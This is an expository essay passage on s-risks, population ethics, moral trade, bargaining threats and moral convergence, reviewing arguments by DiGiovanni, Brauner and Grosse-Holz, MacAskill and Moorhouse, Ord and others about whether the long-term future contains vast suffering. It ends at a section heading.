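Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation on many moral views. If humanity died out, another species might evolve to take its place, or aliens might settle this part of the universe, and either would probably share fewer of our reflected values. Anyone pessimistic about humans in space should probably be more pessimistic about these replacements. Much of the work that prevents extinction also promotes peace and coordination and makes smaller catastrophes less likely. Those catastrophes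 could leave survivors with worse values and a greater risk of losing control of AI.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider that the universe may already contain suffering that humans could relieve. They guess that there is a 20% chance that it is already full of beings or things we would care about, and that a quarter of altruistic resources would then go to reducing what is bad for them. They combine this with the earlier guess that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic ends as on the opposite ones. About 2.5% of the resources in question would then go into creating new suffering, and about 5% into relieving existing suffering. They call these wild guesses, and they treat the two-to-one ratio as an upper limit because there may not be that much suffering within reach.

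Gloor is less favourable. On a purely suffering-focused view, he finds work against extinction from causes other than AI unpromising and possibly harmful, because it makes space settlement more likely. He still says suffering-focused people should not increase the risk of extinction, partly for practical reasons. He estimates about an 80–93% chance that a catastrophe involving nuclear war or a pandemic would only delay space settlement, since some people would probably survive and rebuild. He thinks their civilisation would more likely than not handle the risks worse than ours, though he isn't very confident. An AI that wiped out humanity wouldn't prevent space settlement either, because it would probably settle space itself.

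Gloor's reason is also partly moral. He thinks ethics includes a duty to respect other people's life goals as well as concern for their suffering, and most people very much want humanity to continue. He therefore recommends that people with different views on happiness and suffering work on projects they can all support, such as making AI safer with special attention to the worst failures, improving international cooperation and raising concern for non-human minds.

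## The view that even careful controllers could allow vast suffering

Gloor trusts careful controllers but leaves open what they would care about. People could study a plan for centuries, know exactly how much suffering it involved, and go ahead because they thought something else mattered more. Anthony DiGiovanni made this case in a 2021 reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz. He finds it plausible that future people will be better at moral reflection, but doubts that this should reassure anyone whose main concern is suffering.

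### Better judges and bad outcomes

DiGiovanni distinguishes the claim that our descendants will probably understand ethics better than we do, and so would use their technology better than we would, from the stronger claim that the future they make will be good. The second doesn't follow from the first. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come. DiGiovanni thinks people could repeat the mistake with digital minds, which are even harder to empathise with than animals, though he says it may be too early to extrapolate from present attitudes.

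Someone can accept the weaker claim and agree that descendants should make the final decisions, yet still want to act now to reduce the risk of vast suffering.

### Suffering as the price of happiness

A careful controller with a symmetric view could accept enormous suffering if enough happiness came with it. The most extreme case is the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described in 2003. The table gives an invented example with two worlds, A and B.

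| Group | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in world A | 1,000 | +100 | +100,000 |
| Tormented people in world B | 10,000 | −100 | −1,000,000 |
| Everyone else in world B | 2,000,000 | +1 | +2,000,000 |

In a hypothetical world A, everyone has a wonderful life. In world B, the people in torment number ten times world A's whole population, and everyone else has a life barely worth living. But world B's total of happiness minus suffering is +1,000,000, which is higher than world A's, so anyone who ranks worlds by that total must call world B better.

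Giving suffering extra weight doesn't remove the problem. If each unit of suffering counts ten times as much, the torment in world B comes to −10,000,000, but 20 million barely good lives would outweigh it. Under any fixed exchange rate between happiness and suffering, some version of world B counts as the better world. DiGiovanni therefore favours stronger views, on which no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering. He thinks it highly plausible that a world where everyone flourishes and nobody suffers can't be worse than one containing vast numbers of beings who do nothing but suffer.

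Although a symmetric view permits B, its holders would choose a world with all of B's happiness and none of its torment if they could. The danger arises when avoiding suffering means giving up happiness. Suppose a civilisation could settle distant galaxies at once, or wait until its engineers had made sure that no digital worker would suffer. Waiting would prevent 1,000 units of suffering, but some galaxies would drift out of reach, losing 10,000 units of happiness. A symmetric controller who had checked every figure would settle the galaxies at once, because the happiness lost by waiting would outweigh the suffering prevented.

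DiGiovanni expects something like this on a larger scale. In the average future he imagines, astronomical numbers of beings live in misery, while many more have neutral or happy lives. He compares this future to a milder version of world B. On the suffering-focused views he defends, a great utopia elsewhere wouldn't justify that misery.

### Why survivors may favour spreading life

Longer reflection might not change such a controller's mind. DiGiovanni gives several reasons why people may be biased towards the case for creating more life, whether or not that case is right. A species whose members all thought life wasn't worth its pain would leave few descendants, and cultures that discourage having children tend to shrink. Any civilisation that lasts long enough to settle space is therefore likely to think life is worth spreading.

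Everyday experience may mislead people too. They often put up with suffering for something good, but DiGiovanni suspects that the thing is usually good because it prevents or relieves other suffering. A person who endures a miserable job for the wages may mostly want to avoid hunger, cold and worry. People also face social pressure, and few want to conclude that their parents harmed them by having them, or to be known for saying so.

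DiGiovanni grants that some biases favour his own side. For example, humans have so far experienced deeper suffering than happiness, so they may underestimate how good life could become with better technology. Careful people could learn about all these biases and try to correct for them, as DiGiovanni does. A belief that helps its holders survive may still be true.

The argument is a stronger objection to treating agreement as evidence. If every surviving civilisation would approve of spreading life whether or not it was right, their agreement is weak evidence that it is. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes a similar point about paperclip maximisers. They might delay filling the universe with paperclips while they considered whether to make them green or blue, or to make staples instead, but this reflection would not reassure anyone else.

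### Retribution, dissent and free will

The same commenter trusts their own future judgement more than humanity's, and lists other values that could lead reflective people to allow suffering. One is retribution. Judges with perfect evidence might sentence a digital criminal to a thousand years of pain and sincerely regard this as justice. Surveys can measure how common retributive attitudes are now, but not whether people would keep them after long reflection. Controllers might also severely punish outsiders, or people who reject official beliefs. If they thought a false creed would ruin countless lives, they could see harsh punishment as a kindness to everyone else.

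Controllers could also value free will more than preventing harm. The commenter compares this to the free will theodicy, a religious argument that God allows people to do evil because free will is valuable enough to justify it. A government with this view might refuse to search private computers for suffering minds. The comparison has limits, since many people accept the religious argument and still want the police to stop crimes. But a free society could contain a great deal of suffering if even a few computer owners mistreated minds they could copy by the billion.

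### Wild animals as a test case

Wild nature is a useful test because many thoughtful people value it, and its animals may suffer enormously. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report estimates that there are about 10,000 times as many wild vertebrates as humans, and at least 100 million times as many insects and spiders. Most small animals belong to species that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which soon die. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider it very unclear whether the average wild animal's life is bad, but think it may be.

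One model examines what would happen if humans spread today's mixture of people, farmed animals and wild animals into space. Weighting each creature's welfare by its number of neurons made the result good overall, while weighting it by the square root of that number made the result bad. The square root gives small animals much more weight relative to humans. A creature with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth as much under the first method, but a thousandth as much under the second. Two careful controllers who agreed on every fact about insects could therefore still disagree about whether to take them to other planets.

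DiGiovanni acknowledges that wild animal suffering is also one of the best reasons for suffering-focused people to want humanity to survive. If humans kept wildlife out of space and used biotechnology to improve animals' lives on Earth, there might be far less suffering than if humans died out and left nature as it is.

He doesn't expect this to happen by default. Factory farming could end because another kind of food becomes easier to produce, but improving the lives of wild animals would take a large, coordinated effort that conservationists would probably resist. Even many ethical vegans object to intervening in nature. Their objection is troubling for anyone who relies on moral progress, because they already care enough about animals to have changed their own lives to avoid harming them.

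DiGiovanni also calculates how small a chance of spreading wildlife would cancel the benefit of ending all wild-animal suffering on Earth. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that humans will fill a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals, or run simulations on the same scale, the expected addition is one Earth's worth of wildlife, which is enough to offset that benefit. He considers a million planets conservative, given that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10 trillion stars. People who distrust calculations based on tiny probabilities may not be persuaded, but the chance could be much higher than one in a million, since some people already hope to spread life to other planets.

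### Leaving the victims out of the process

A careful process could also go wrong at the start, if it consults only some of the beings it will affect. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent machine should work out and act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Animals and digital minds would matter only as much as those idealised humans cared about them. Yudkowsky argues that this should be enough, because idealised humans would recognise that these beings count if they ought to.

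Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, replies that nobody would accept the same answer if the process left out some humans. If the machine extrapolated only the wishes of men, or of the chief executive of the company that built it, those people might come to care equally about everyone else after enough thought, but relying on that would be a serious risk for those left out. Moret thinks the risk is greater for other species, because people tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and humans already make animals suffer on a vast scale for the pleasure of eating them.

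Leaving animals and digital minds out of moral concern could also do more damage than leaving out some humans. Copying digital minds may take far fewer resources than raising humans. Suffering humans would try to escape or seize control, so someone would have to suppress them, whereas wild animals can go on suffering for millions of years with no one controlling them. Pain is also harder to recognize in an insect or a computer program than in a human. Some suffering might even begin by accident, if badly cleaned spacecraft carried microbes to a planet where they eventually evolved into animals that can feel.

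Moret's alternative includes every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient. The machine would model what a squirrel, for example, would want if it could understand and reflect on its situation. At each moment, the machine would act on the extrapolated wishes of all such beings then in existence, including new ones as soon as they existed. Moret avoids the rule of satisfying whoever exists after the machine has acted, because the machine could then create enormous numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and ignore everyone else.

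Under this proposal, a simulated animal in agony would immediately have a say in whether the simulation continued. Moret concludes that it would become almost impossible for the machine to cause or allow vast suffering. That seems too strong, because the machine would still have to recognise the animal as possibly sentient, and the result would depend on how it combined conflicting wishes. In Althaus and Gloor's imagined future, the happy outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one. If the machine gave every being equal weight and the happy majority wanted things to continue, the suffering would continue even though the victims' wishes had been counted. Moret also accepts that other considerations could outweigh the moral case for the proposal, and that it is unclear which approach would be best to try in practice.

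### Complex value and simple suffering

Many people who think about the long-term future believe that value is complex. They think a really good world needs many things together, perhaps including friendship, freedom, knowledge and variety, and that a world with only some of them would be far worse. They often reject the philosopher Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, an imagined device that could give people any experiences they liked, because they want their lives to be real as well as enjoyable.

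A world seems to need much less to be terrible than to be very good. DiGiovanni cites a comparison by the philosopher Thomas Hurka between two worlds, one containing only intense, mindless pleasure and the other only intense physical pain. The first may be good, but not very good, while the second is terrible. Being alone can make pain worse, but intense pain is terrible even without isolation.

If this is right, it weakens Christiano's argument that a small amount of deliberate effort to do good could account for most of the future's value. Suppose one future in ten achieves the right combination and contains good worth +100, the other nine contain nothing of value, and every future contains some suffering. The expected value of the good is then +10, so suffering worse than −10 per future would make the overall expected value negative. If value were simple and every future achieved +100,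 the suffering would have to be worse than −100 per future to have the same effect.

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also argues that a civilisation could avoid catastrophe and still fall far short of what was possible. He responds by looking for ways to make good futures better. DiGiovanni is more worried about how much suffering the mediocre futures would contain.

The argument has a gap, as DiGiovanni partly recognises. Someone who thinks the best things are complex may still believe that simple pleasure can cancel out simple pain, and on that view a mediocre future full of pleasure might be good overall. Hurka's example is also slightly unfair, because it describes the pleasure as "mindless" but not the pain. The complexity of value is a reason to expect less good, but doesn't by itself imply more suffering. For someone who wants to prevent the worst suffering, the simplicity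 of suffering matters more, because simple things are easier to produce by accident.

### Suffering relieved and caused in space

Humans might reduce total suffering if they found and relieved a lot of it elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the guesses described earlier to compare how much suffering humans would relieve with how much they would cause. DiGiovanni accepts all their numbers except one. They assume future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic ends as on anti-altruistic ones, but he thinks the ratio will be at most 10.

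The table shows both calculations. It uses Brauner and Grosse-Holz's rounding, in which a ratio of 40 to 1 means that one fortieth of the resources goes to anti-altruistic ends. The percentages are shares of all the resources that agents devote to altruistic and anti-altruistic ends.

| Step | At 40 to 1 | At 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share spent on altruistic ends | 97.5% | 90% |
| Chance that the universe already contains things we would care about | 20% | 20% |
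| Share of altruistic spending that then goes to relieving suffering | 25% | 25% |
| Suffering relieved (the three rows above multiplied together) | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Suffering caused (the share spent on anti-altruistic ends) | 2.5% | 10% |

If the ratio were 10 to 1, humans would instead cause more than twice as much suffering as they relieved. The two amounts balance at about 20 to 1, and nobody has good enough evidence to tell whether the actual ratio will be higher or lower. The other guesses matter almost as much. If the chance that the universe already contains things we would care about were 10% instead of 20%, humans would cause slightly more suffering than they relieved even at 40 to 1.

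DiGiovanni prefers a lower ratio partly because he thinks well-meaning people could increase suffering by trying to help. If they filled a region with life, believing this was kind, they might create more extreme suffering than they relieved. Treating such efforts separately would be clearer, since these people wouldn't want anyone to suffer, but the original calculation has no separate category for them.

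It also leaves out suffering that nobody intends, which may be a more serious omission. At 40 to 1, the suffering relieved exceeds the suffering caused by a margin equivalent to 2.4% of the spending in question. Suppose future agents also spent ten times that total on everything else, including industry and research. If about a quarter of 1% of this additional spending produced suffering as efficiently as deliberate cruelty would, the benefit would disappear. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think accidental suffering would take far more resources per unit than deliberate suffering, so the true threshold is probably higher. But the omitted suffering includes that of digital workers and in simulations, which is among the main reasons for worrying about s-risks.

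DiGiovanni also questions whether suffering-focused people should take much comfort in human survival on the grounds that someone worse might settle space if humans died out. If the chance that others would settle it is p, they would have to be more than 1/p times as bad as humans for human survival to reduce expected suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put that chance at 30%, so the others would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone knows enough about alien civilisations to be confident that they would be. Like the other writers, he opposes trying to make extinction more likely, and recommends working directly on s-risks instead.

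### The optimists' replies

Optimists can answer that a rich civilisation would have enough resources to prevent suffering, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect in the case of digital workers. DiGiovanni agrees that an advanced civilisation could reduce suffering on other planets with fairly few resources. If so, careful controllers with ordinary values might remove most suffering, even if they cared more about happiness.

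This reply works less well for strict symmetric controllers, who would compare the suffering they could prevent with the happiness they could create using the same resources. Suppose minds designed for bliss are so efficient that one unit of resources could either create 1,000 units of bliss or spare digital workers 100 units of suffering. A strict maximiser would create the bliss, and would keep doing so for as long as those figures held. Preventing the suffering could take a small share of the civilisation's resources and still never be the best use of them. Most people don't reason so strictly, and many would feel obliged to help the workers first. The optimists' case is therefore stronger if controllers hold a mixture of values than if they apply a single theory consistently.

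Optimists can also reject the ethics behind the critique. Someone who thinks no happiness can outweigh torture may have to refuse an extremely long and wonderful life because it includes a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years, which seems strange. But many people would turn down a week of the worst possible torture whatever happiness they were promised afterwards, so intuitions about extreme cases support both sides.

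Every theory of population ethics has some unwelcome result. Arrhenius proved that five principles, each very hard to deny, can't all be true. To avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion, DiGiovanni gives up the principle that, roughly, enough excellent lives can make up for one slightly bad life. One reader of DiGiovanni's critique pointed out that Arrhenius's proof assumes a finite number of small steps leads from a very good life to a very bad one. People who think some suffering differs in kind from the rest can deny this assumption, and so might avoid Arrhenius's result.

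Even people who share DiGiovanni's priorities disagree about what to expect from humanity. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote the philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use technology to abolish suffering. He argues that only humans or their superintelligent successors could end the cruelties of nature, and that their responsibilities may eventually extend to the whole observable universe. His hopes depend on future people deciding to end these cruelties, a step many ethical vegans now oppose.

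## The view that bargaining between different values can replace agreement

Pearce's hopes might not depend on winning most people over. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to go on disagreeing even after reflection, but think a minority might be enough. If some people end up with good values and want to spend most of their resources on those values, they could bargain with everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider minorities as small as one in a million, or about 8,000 people in today's population.

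They compare moral bargaining to a multi-millionaire trying to collect every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. The collector owns a very small part of the world's wealth, and some museums will refuse to sell. But most owners would rather have the money than the coin, so the collector could still buy most of the coins.

### Paying others to act on your values

A *moral trade* is an exchange made possible by the parties' different moral views. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to poverty charities. Both think the deal makes the world better, even though neither has changed the other's mind.

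MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to digital minds. Even if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, the minority who do care could pay the majority to treat these minds well, as long as good treatment is cheap.

The smaller the minority's share of resources, the cheaper it must be to prevent the suffering. Suppose people who are indifferent to their digital workers own 99% of a civilisation's resources, and people who care about the workers own the other 1%. If switching to painless workers would cost the indifferent owners 0.2% of what they have, the minority could offer them twice the cost and still keep more than half its wealth. If the switch would cost 5%, the minority's entire wealth would pay for switching only about a fifth of the workers. The argument therefore relies on the same assumption that Brauner and Grosse-Holz made without evidence, that removing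 most suffering costs little.

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria has to know that Paul has really given up meat, which Ord calls *factual trust*, and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway, which Ord calls *counterfactual trust*. Receipts, inspections and deposits that a cheat would forfeit can help with factual trust, but contract law can't help with counterfactual trust.

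MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to find and negotiate deals at very little cost, and to make contracts that nobody can break, which would prevent most broken promises. But an inspector of digital workers would have to establish whether they were in pain, and a contract can't settle that if nobody knows which computations are conscious.

Counterfactual trust could be even harder to establish, because an owner who had always meant to use painless workers could claim otherwise and collect the payment. Worse, Ord warns that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. Ord's answer is that people would stop making such offers if the offers made things worse overall. This is less reassuring for digital minds than for meat, because an owner might make billions of copies of suffering workers before the buyers noticed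 that their offers were making things worse.

There is little practical experience with moral trade. During the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. In 2000, for example, a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader, while a Nader supporter in a closely fought state voted for Gore. A site called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties in 2012 and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before any trades took place. Ord thinks the gains from moral trade could be large, though probably smaller than those from ordinary trade.

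A deal is also only sure to look better to the people who make it, and digital workers would not be at the table.

### When two sets of values can share the same resources

Groups that want different things from the universe can trade. Some might want habitable planets, while others might want beautiful regions left alone. Some may want resources soon or near home, while others don't mind when or where they get them.

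In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, most people would be happy with a pleasant, prosperous civilisation in the Milky Way, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants the greatest possible sum of welfare. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) estimates that our civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies, so the utilitarians would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

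Other groups could share the same resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse call two moral views *resource-compatible* if one use of resources can almost fully satisfy both. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build a society of blissful, wise beings. If each group judged this society 90% as good as one designed for that group alone, both groups would do far better by sharing all the resources than by taking half each. If they judged it only 30% as good, they would do better to split the resources.

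Similar values don't guarantee a good bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods. Either could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper, since no act of worship would satisfy them both.

Bargaining is hardest when preferences are *linear* in resources, meaning that twice the resources are worth twice as much. Two groups with linear preferences will both want every galaxy, and each will probably want to fill it with something very specific. A group that gives up a galaxy then loses all of that galaxy's value, and the other group may have nothing to offer that is worth more.

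It therefore matters how much people with good values would own before any trading began. Today, hardly anyone has linear preferences on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. In a much richer civilisation, many other people might develop such preferences after satisfying their more modest wants or reflecting at length with AI advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if 1 in N people is an altruist at the time of the bargaining, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences.

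If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, for example, altruists would be about one in 100 of those competing for distant galaxies, and would still be heavily outnumbered. They might also disagree with one another, so the share holding any one moral view could be even smaller.

MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor suggest a partial solution in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). People with linear preferences could agree to fund something that all of them value a little. In the paper's example, people could spend their resources on simulations of themselves or on a shared good, "consensium", which each values a thousand times less. If they all fund consensium, each gets a million times as much of it as they could fund alone, and is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

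Preventing agony might be a shared good of this kind, because most people mind it at least slightly. But the gain from pooling resources depends on how many people take part. If ten equally rich rulers pooled their money, they could buy ten times as much of the shared good as each could alone. If each valued it a thousand times less than their private goals, they would still do better to keep their money. Everyone also benefits from a shared good whether or not they pay, so each person would need a reason to contribute rather than rely on others.

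### Threats

Bargaining can also give people a reason to create suffering. Baumann's typology includes strategic suffering, and MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how it could arise between groups with different values. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't care about them. Alice can commit to mistreating huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he hands them over, she spends them on things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Bob will probably think either outcome is worse than if Alice had never existed.

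Alice could instead threaten to withhold something good, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think a threat to cause harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources. This is bad for people who care most about preventing suffering. Others may be willing to prevent it in exchange for few resources, but they may also be willing to cause it if doing so takes few resources.

Better technology could make both kinds of deal more reliable. Unbreakable contracts would help Victoria trust Paul, but they might also make Alice's threats against Bob more believable. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill worries that groups might alter their own minds, or bind themselves in some other way, so that they would have to carry out a threat if the victim refused.

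A small number of carried-out threats could cancel a great deal of good. Imagine a civilisation that uses 98% of its resources well and spends 2% on carrying out threats. For someone who counts each unit spent on threats 50 times as heavily as a unit of good, the total is:

0.98 − (0.02 × 50) = 0.98 − 1.00 = −0.02

The future comes out slightly worse than nothing, even though 98% of the resources went to good ends. Someone who counted good and bad equally would put the total at 0.96 and might call it a triumph. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar case, in which 1% of resources go to the worst possible threats and bads count 100 times as much as goods.

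If bads count w times as much as goods, the future becomes worse than nothing once threats take up more than 1/(1 + w) of resources. At a weight of 50, that threshold is just under 2%. MacAskill estimates that a person who is unsure about ethics should give bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods, which would put the threshold between about 9% and 20%.

The total may be irrelevant to anyone whose concern is the worst suffering. Two per cent of 20 billion galaxies is 400 million galaxies, and a civilisation that devoted their resources to what its victims most feared would cause immense suffering, however well things went elsewhere.

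Nobody knows what the real share would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into threats closely. They add that little public writing exists, partly because researchers are reluctant to publish when learning about threats can make them more likely.

A threat can also do damage even if no one carries it out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples and have little left to spend on digital minds or anything else.

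Laws could help, since most countries already punish blackmail and many threats of violence. But existing laws still allow the threats that worry MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think this suggests it may be very hard to define objectively which threats to ban. They also doubt that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would last. One reader wondered whether growing intelligence would solve the problem if there were moral facts to discover. The reply in Forethought's newsletter was that many people might still not act on the right moral views.

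### How the verdict depends on the moral view

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether trade would lead to a *mostly-great future*, which they define as one at least half as good as the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. The table gives their answers, assuming that threats that are carried out use a small but meaningful share of resources.

| How someone values the future | If bads don't weigh much more than goods | If bads weigh much more |
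|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, and goods and bads count together | Likely | Unlikely |
| Value has an upper limit, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely, with a total of zero at most | Unlikely, with a total probably below zero |
| Value has no upper limit | Uncertain, and unlikely unless others' values are resource-compatible | Unlikely |

Counting together means subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the limit. Counting separately means applying a limit to the goods, valuing the bads on their own scale, and then combining the two.

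The difference can be large. Suppose one happy star system is enough to get halfway to the upper limit on good, and one horrible star system is as bad as a happy one is good. A civilisation fills 10²² star systems, all happy except for one horrible one. The horrible system makes almost no difference to someone who counts good and bad together. For someone who counts them separately, the happy systems can't bring the total good above the limit, and the horrible system cancels half of that good.

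Only one of the six answers is "likely", and it depends on counting goods and bads together, which MacAskill and Moorhouse find somewhat implausible. On that view, if goods and bads almost exactly balanced across millions of galaxies, adding a single pleasant star system could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one, which seems strange.

If society could prevent threats, trade would fall short of a mostly-great future only for people whose values are linear in resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that society should try hard to prevent these threats, even if doing so requires sacrifices. They also want to set aside a small share of resources for groups whose wants are easy to satisfy, since even that share could achieve a great deal by those groups' standards.

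### What could stop the bargaining

Trade needs more than one party. If a few people hold all the power, it is less likely that any of them has good values, and people who do care about digital minds may have nothing to offer. A dictator who owned everything would have no reason to bargain with them.

Under majority rule, a majority might ban something that it doesn't value but a minority values very highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which arguably forbid something that a minority prizes and that does little social harm. But bans could also protect the powerless. If most people disliked cruelty to digital workers even slightly, they could outlaw it, and nobody would have to pay the owners to stop.

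The decision procedure matters too. Voters might choose whatever shows loyalty to their group. A system designed to give people what they want may produce very different results from one designed to combine their best judgements about what is right.

Timing is another difficulty. People whose wants are still modest might settle for a modest share now, but once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be linear and much harder to satisfy. People today also don't know what they would want after reflection, so they may be readier to accept a fair process now than they would be later. But an early bargain would reflect the values people held before that reflection. If most of those who would eventually care about digital minds hadn't yet thought about them, the minority willing to give up resources for the welfare of digital minds would be smaller than in a later bargain.

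### MacAskill's revised estimate

These arguments raised MacAskill's estimate of the expected value of the future if humanity survives. The estimate uses a scale on which human extinction with no worthwhile successor counts as 0% and the best feasible future as 100%. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put it at less than 1%. Some of the arguments in the essay with Moorhouse raised it to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

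The figure is the average share of the best achievable value that possible futures contain, not a 90–95% chance of terrible suffering. On this scale, a future with good worth 0.07 and no suffering scores 7%, and so does a future with good worth 0.57 and suffering worth −0.50. Someone trying to prevent the worst suffering would consider these two futures vastly different.

Moorhouse also points out in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that a future can score close to zero and still be a wonderful place to live. A world much like ours with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but its joy and freedom would be real. Moorhouse adds that the series leaves out negative futures to keep its argument focused, and that neither author thinks such futures are very unlikely in absolute terms.

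MacAskill sets s-risks aside when explaining why trade is grounds for optimism, and calls this "a big caveat". Elsewhere in the series, he suspects, without much confidence, that trying to make good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks. This is partly because he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and partly because it is hard to find anything that reliably makes s-risks less likely.

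## Would careful reflection lead different people to the same values?

If the owners of digital workers came to care about them on reflection, nobody would have to pay the owners to treat them well. MacAskill and Moorhouse place their hopes in trade because they doubt that most people with power would reach WAM-convergence, the widespread, accurate and motivating agreement described earlier, even under reasonably good conditions. If they are wrong, it hardly matters who is in charge, because even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable, coming to want it and mostly achieving it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

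*Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned early draft, illustrates how much the likelihood of convergence matters. If convergence has a 50% chance, the best plan is probably to get civilisation safely through the next few centuries and leave the rest to our descendants. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point raises the chance of the best outcome by only one in 100 billion, and promoting good values now looks far more useful. Avoiding the worst outcome, which this calculation doesn't cover, may take much less agreement.

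### The dilemma about moral truth

WAM-convergence requires an unusual motivation: wanting to do good *de dicto*, which means wanting to do whatever is best. Suppose Nadia and Tom both spend their weekends fighting poverty, but only Nadia has this motivation. If they learned that something else mattered more, Nadia would switch to it, while Tom would keep fighting poverty.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think few people are like Nadia. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would see no reason to put their partner's interests above a stranger's, but they would probably still buy the present. Hearing the arguments might not help either, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought can fail to persuade them today. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online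 privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

Their main argument is that if moral realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird, which creates a dilemma. If moral beliefs motivate by their nature, people may avoid learning a truth that would make them want things they now find repellent. If moral beliefs don't motivate, people can learn the truth and ignore it. *Should we expect moral convergence?* similarly argues that people may start far from the truth, because human preferences owe a great deal to the fact that monkeys, rather than bees, lobsters or tigers, developed higher intelligence. It would be a lucky accident if monkeys' descendants had started out close enough to the truth to find it.

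If antirealism is true, the gap between morality and motivation shrinks, because what is good from a person's perspective is roughly what that person would want after reflection. But then nothing guarantees that different people would reach the same values by reflecting. An antirealist could claim that there is one correct way to reflect, but MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that anyone suspicious of objective moral facts should be just as suspicious of an objectively correct way to reflect.

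The realist half of the dilemma seems weaker for preventing agony than for achieving utopia, because hardly any moral claim is less alien than the claim that agony is bad. People might still balk at how far that claim extends, for instance if they had to redesign the lives of insects or slow down an economy for the sake of some subprograms.

### Free parameters

The antirealist half depends on what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "free parameters", the many questions that a moral view leaves open. Suppose two people reflect until both are classical utilitarians. They still have to decide what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and which brains or machines produce those experiences most efficiently. One might settle on serene contentment and the other on an ecstasy that no human has ever felt. Each would want to fill the galaxies with their own choice and would regard the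 other's galaxies as mostly wasted. If nothing about the experiences shows who is right, the two have no reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare relying on shared human preferences here to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

Even if two people will probably agree on each part of a moral view, they may not agree on all of it. Suppose a moral view has ten free parameters, and two people have an 80% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. They will agree on all ten only about 11% of the time. Reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give intuitions relative to simple theories and how far to move from one's initial views.

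### Walking away from a shared starting point

Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, which are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate values can seem to agree. For example, someone who wants people to feel pleasure and someone who wants them to get what they prefer will both build hospitals. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that with much better technology these two might want different futures, because a life designed for maximum pleasure could become a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

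They also think people agree partly because nobody has reflected for very long. They compare reflection to walking through a space of possible views. Two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres will still be near each other, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Technology could move people's views further apart, as people redesign their own minds or take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities.

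MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the walk as at least partly random. In a simple model of this, two people start together and each takes n steps of length 1 in random directions. The typical distance between them is √(2n), which is about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. If something also draws both of them towards the same point, so that each moves a tenth of the way to it before every random step, the typical distance between them levels off at about 3.2.

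Picturing reflection as a random walk can't show that it drives people apart, because this means assuming that nothing pulls them together, which people who expect convergence deny.

### What might pull people together

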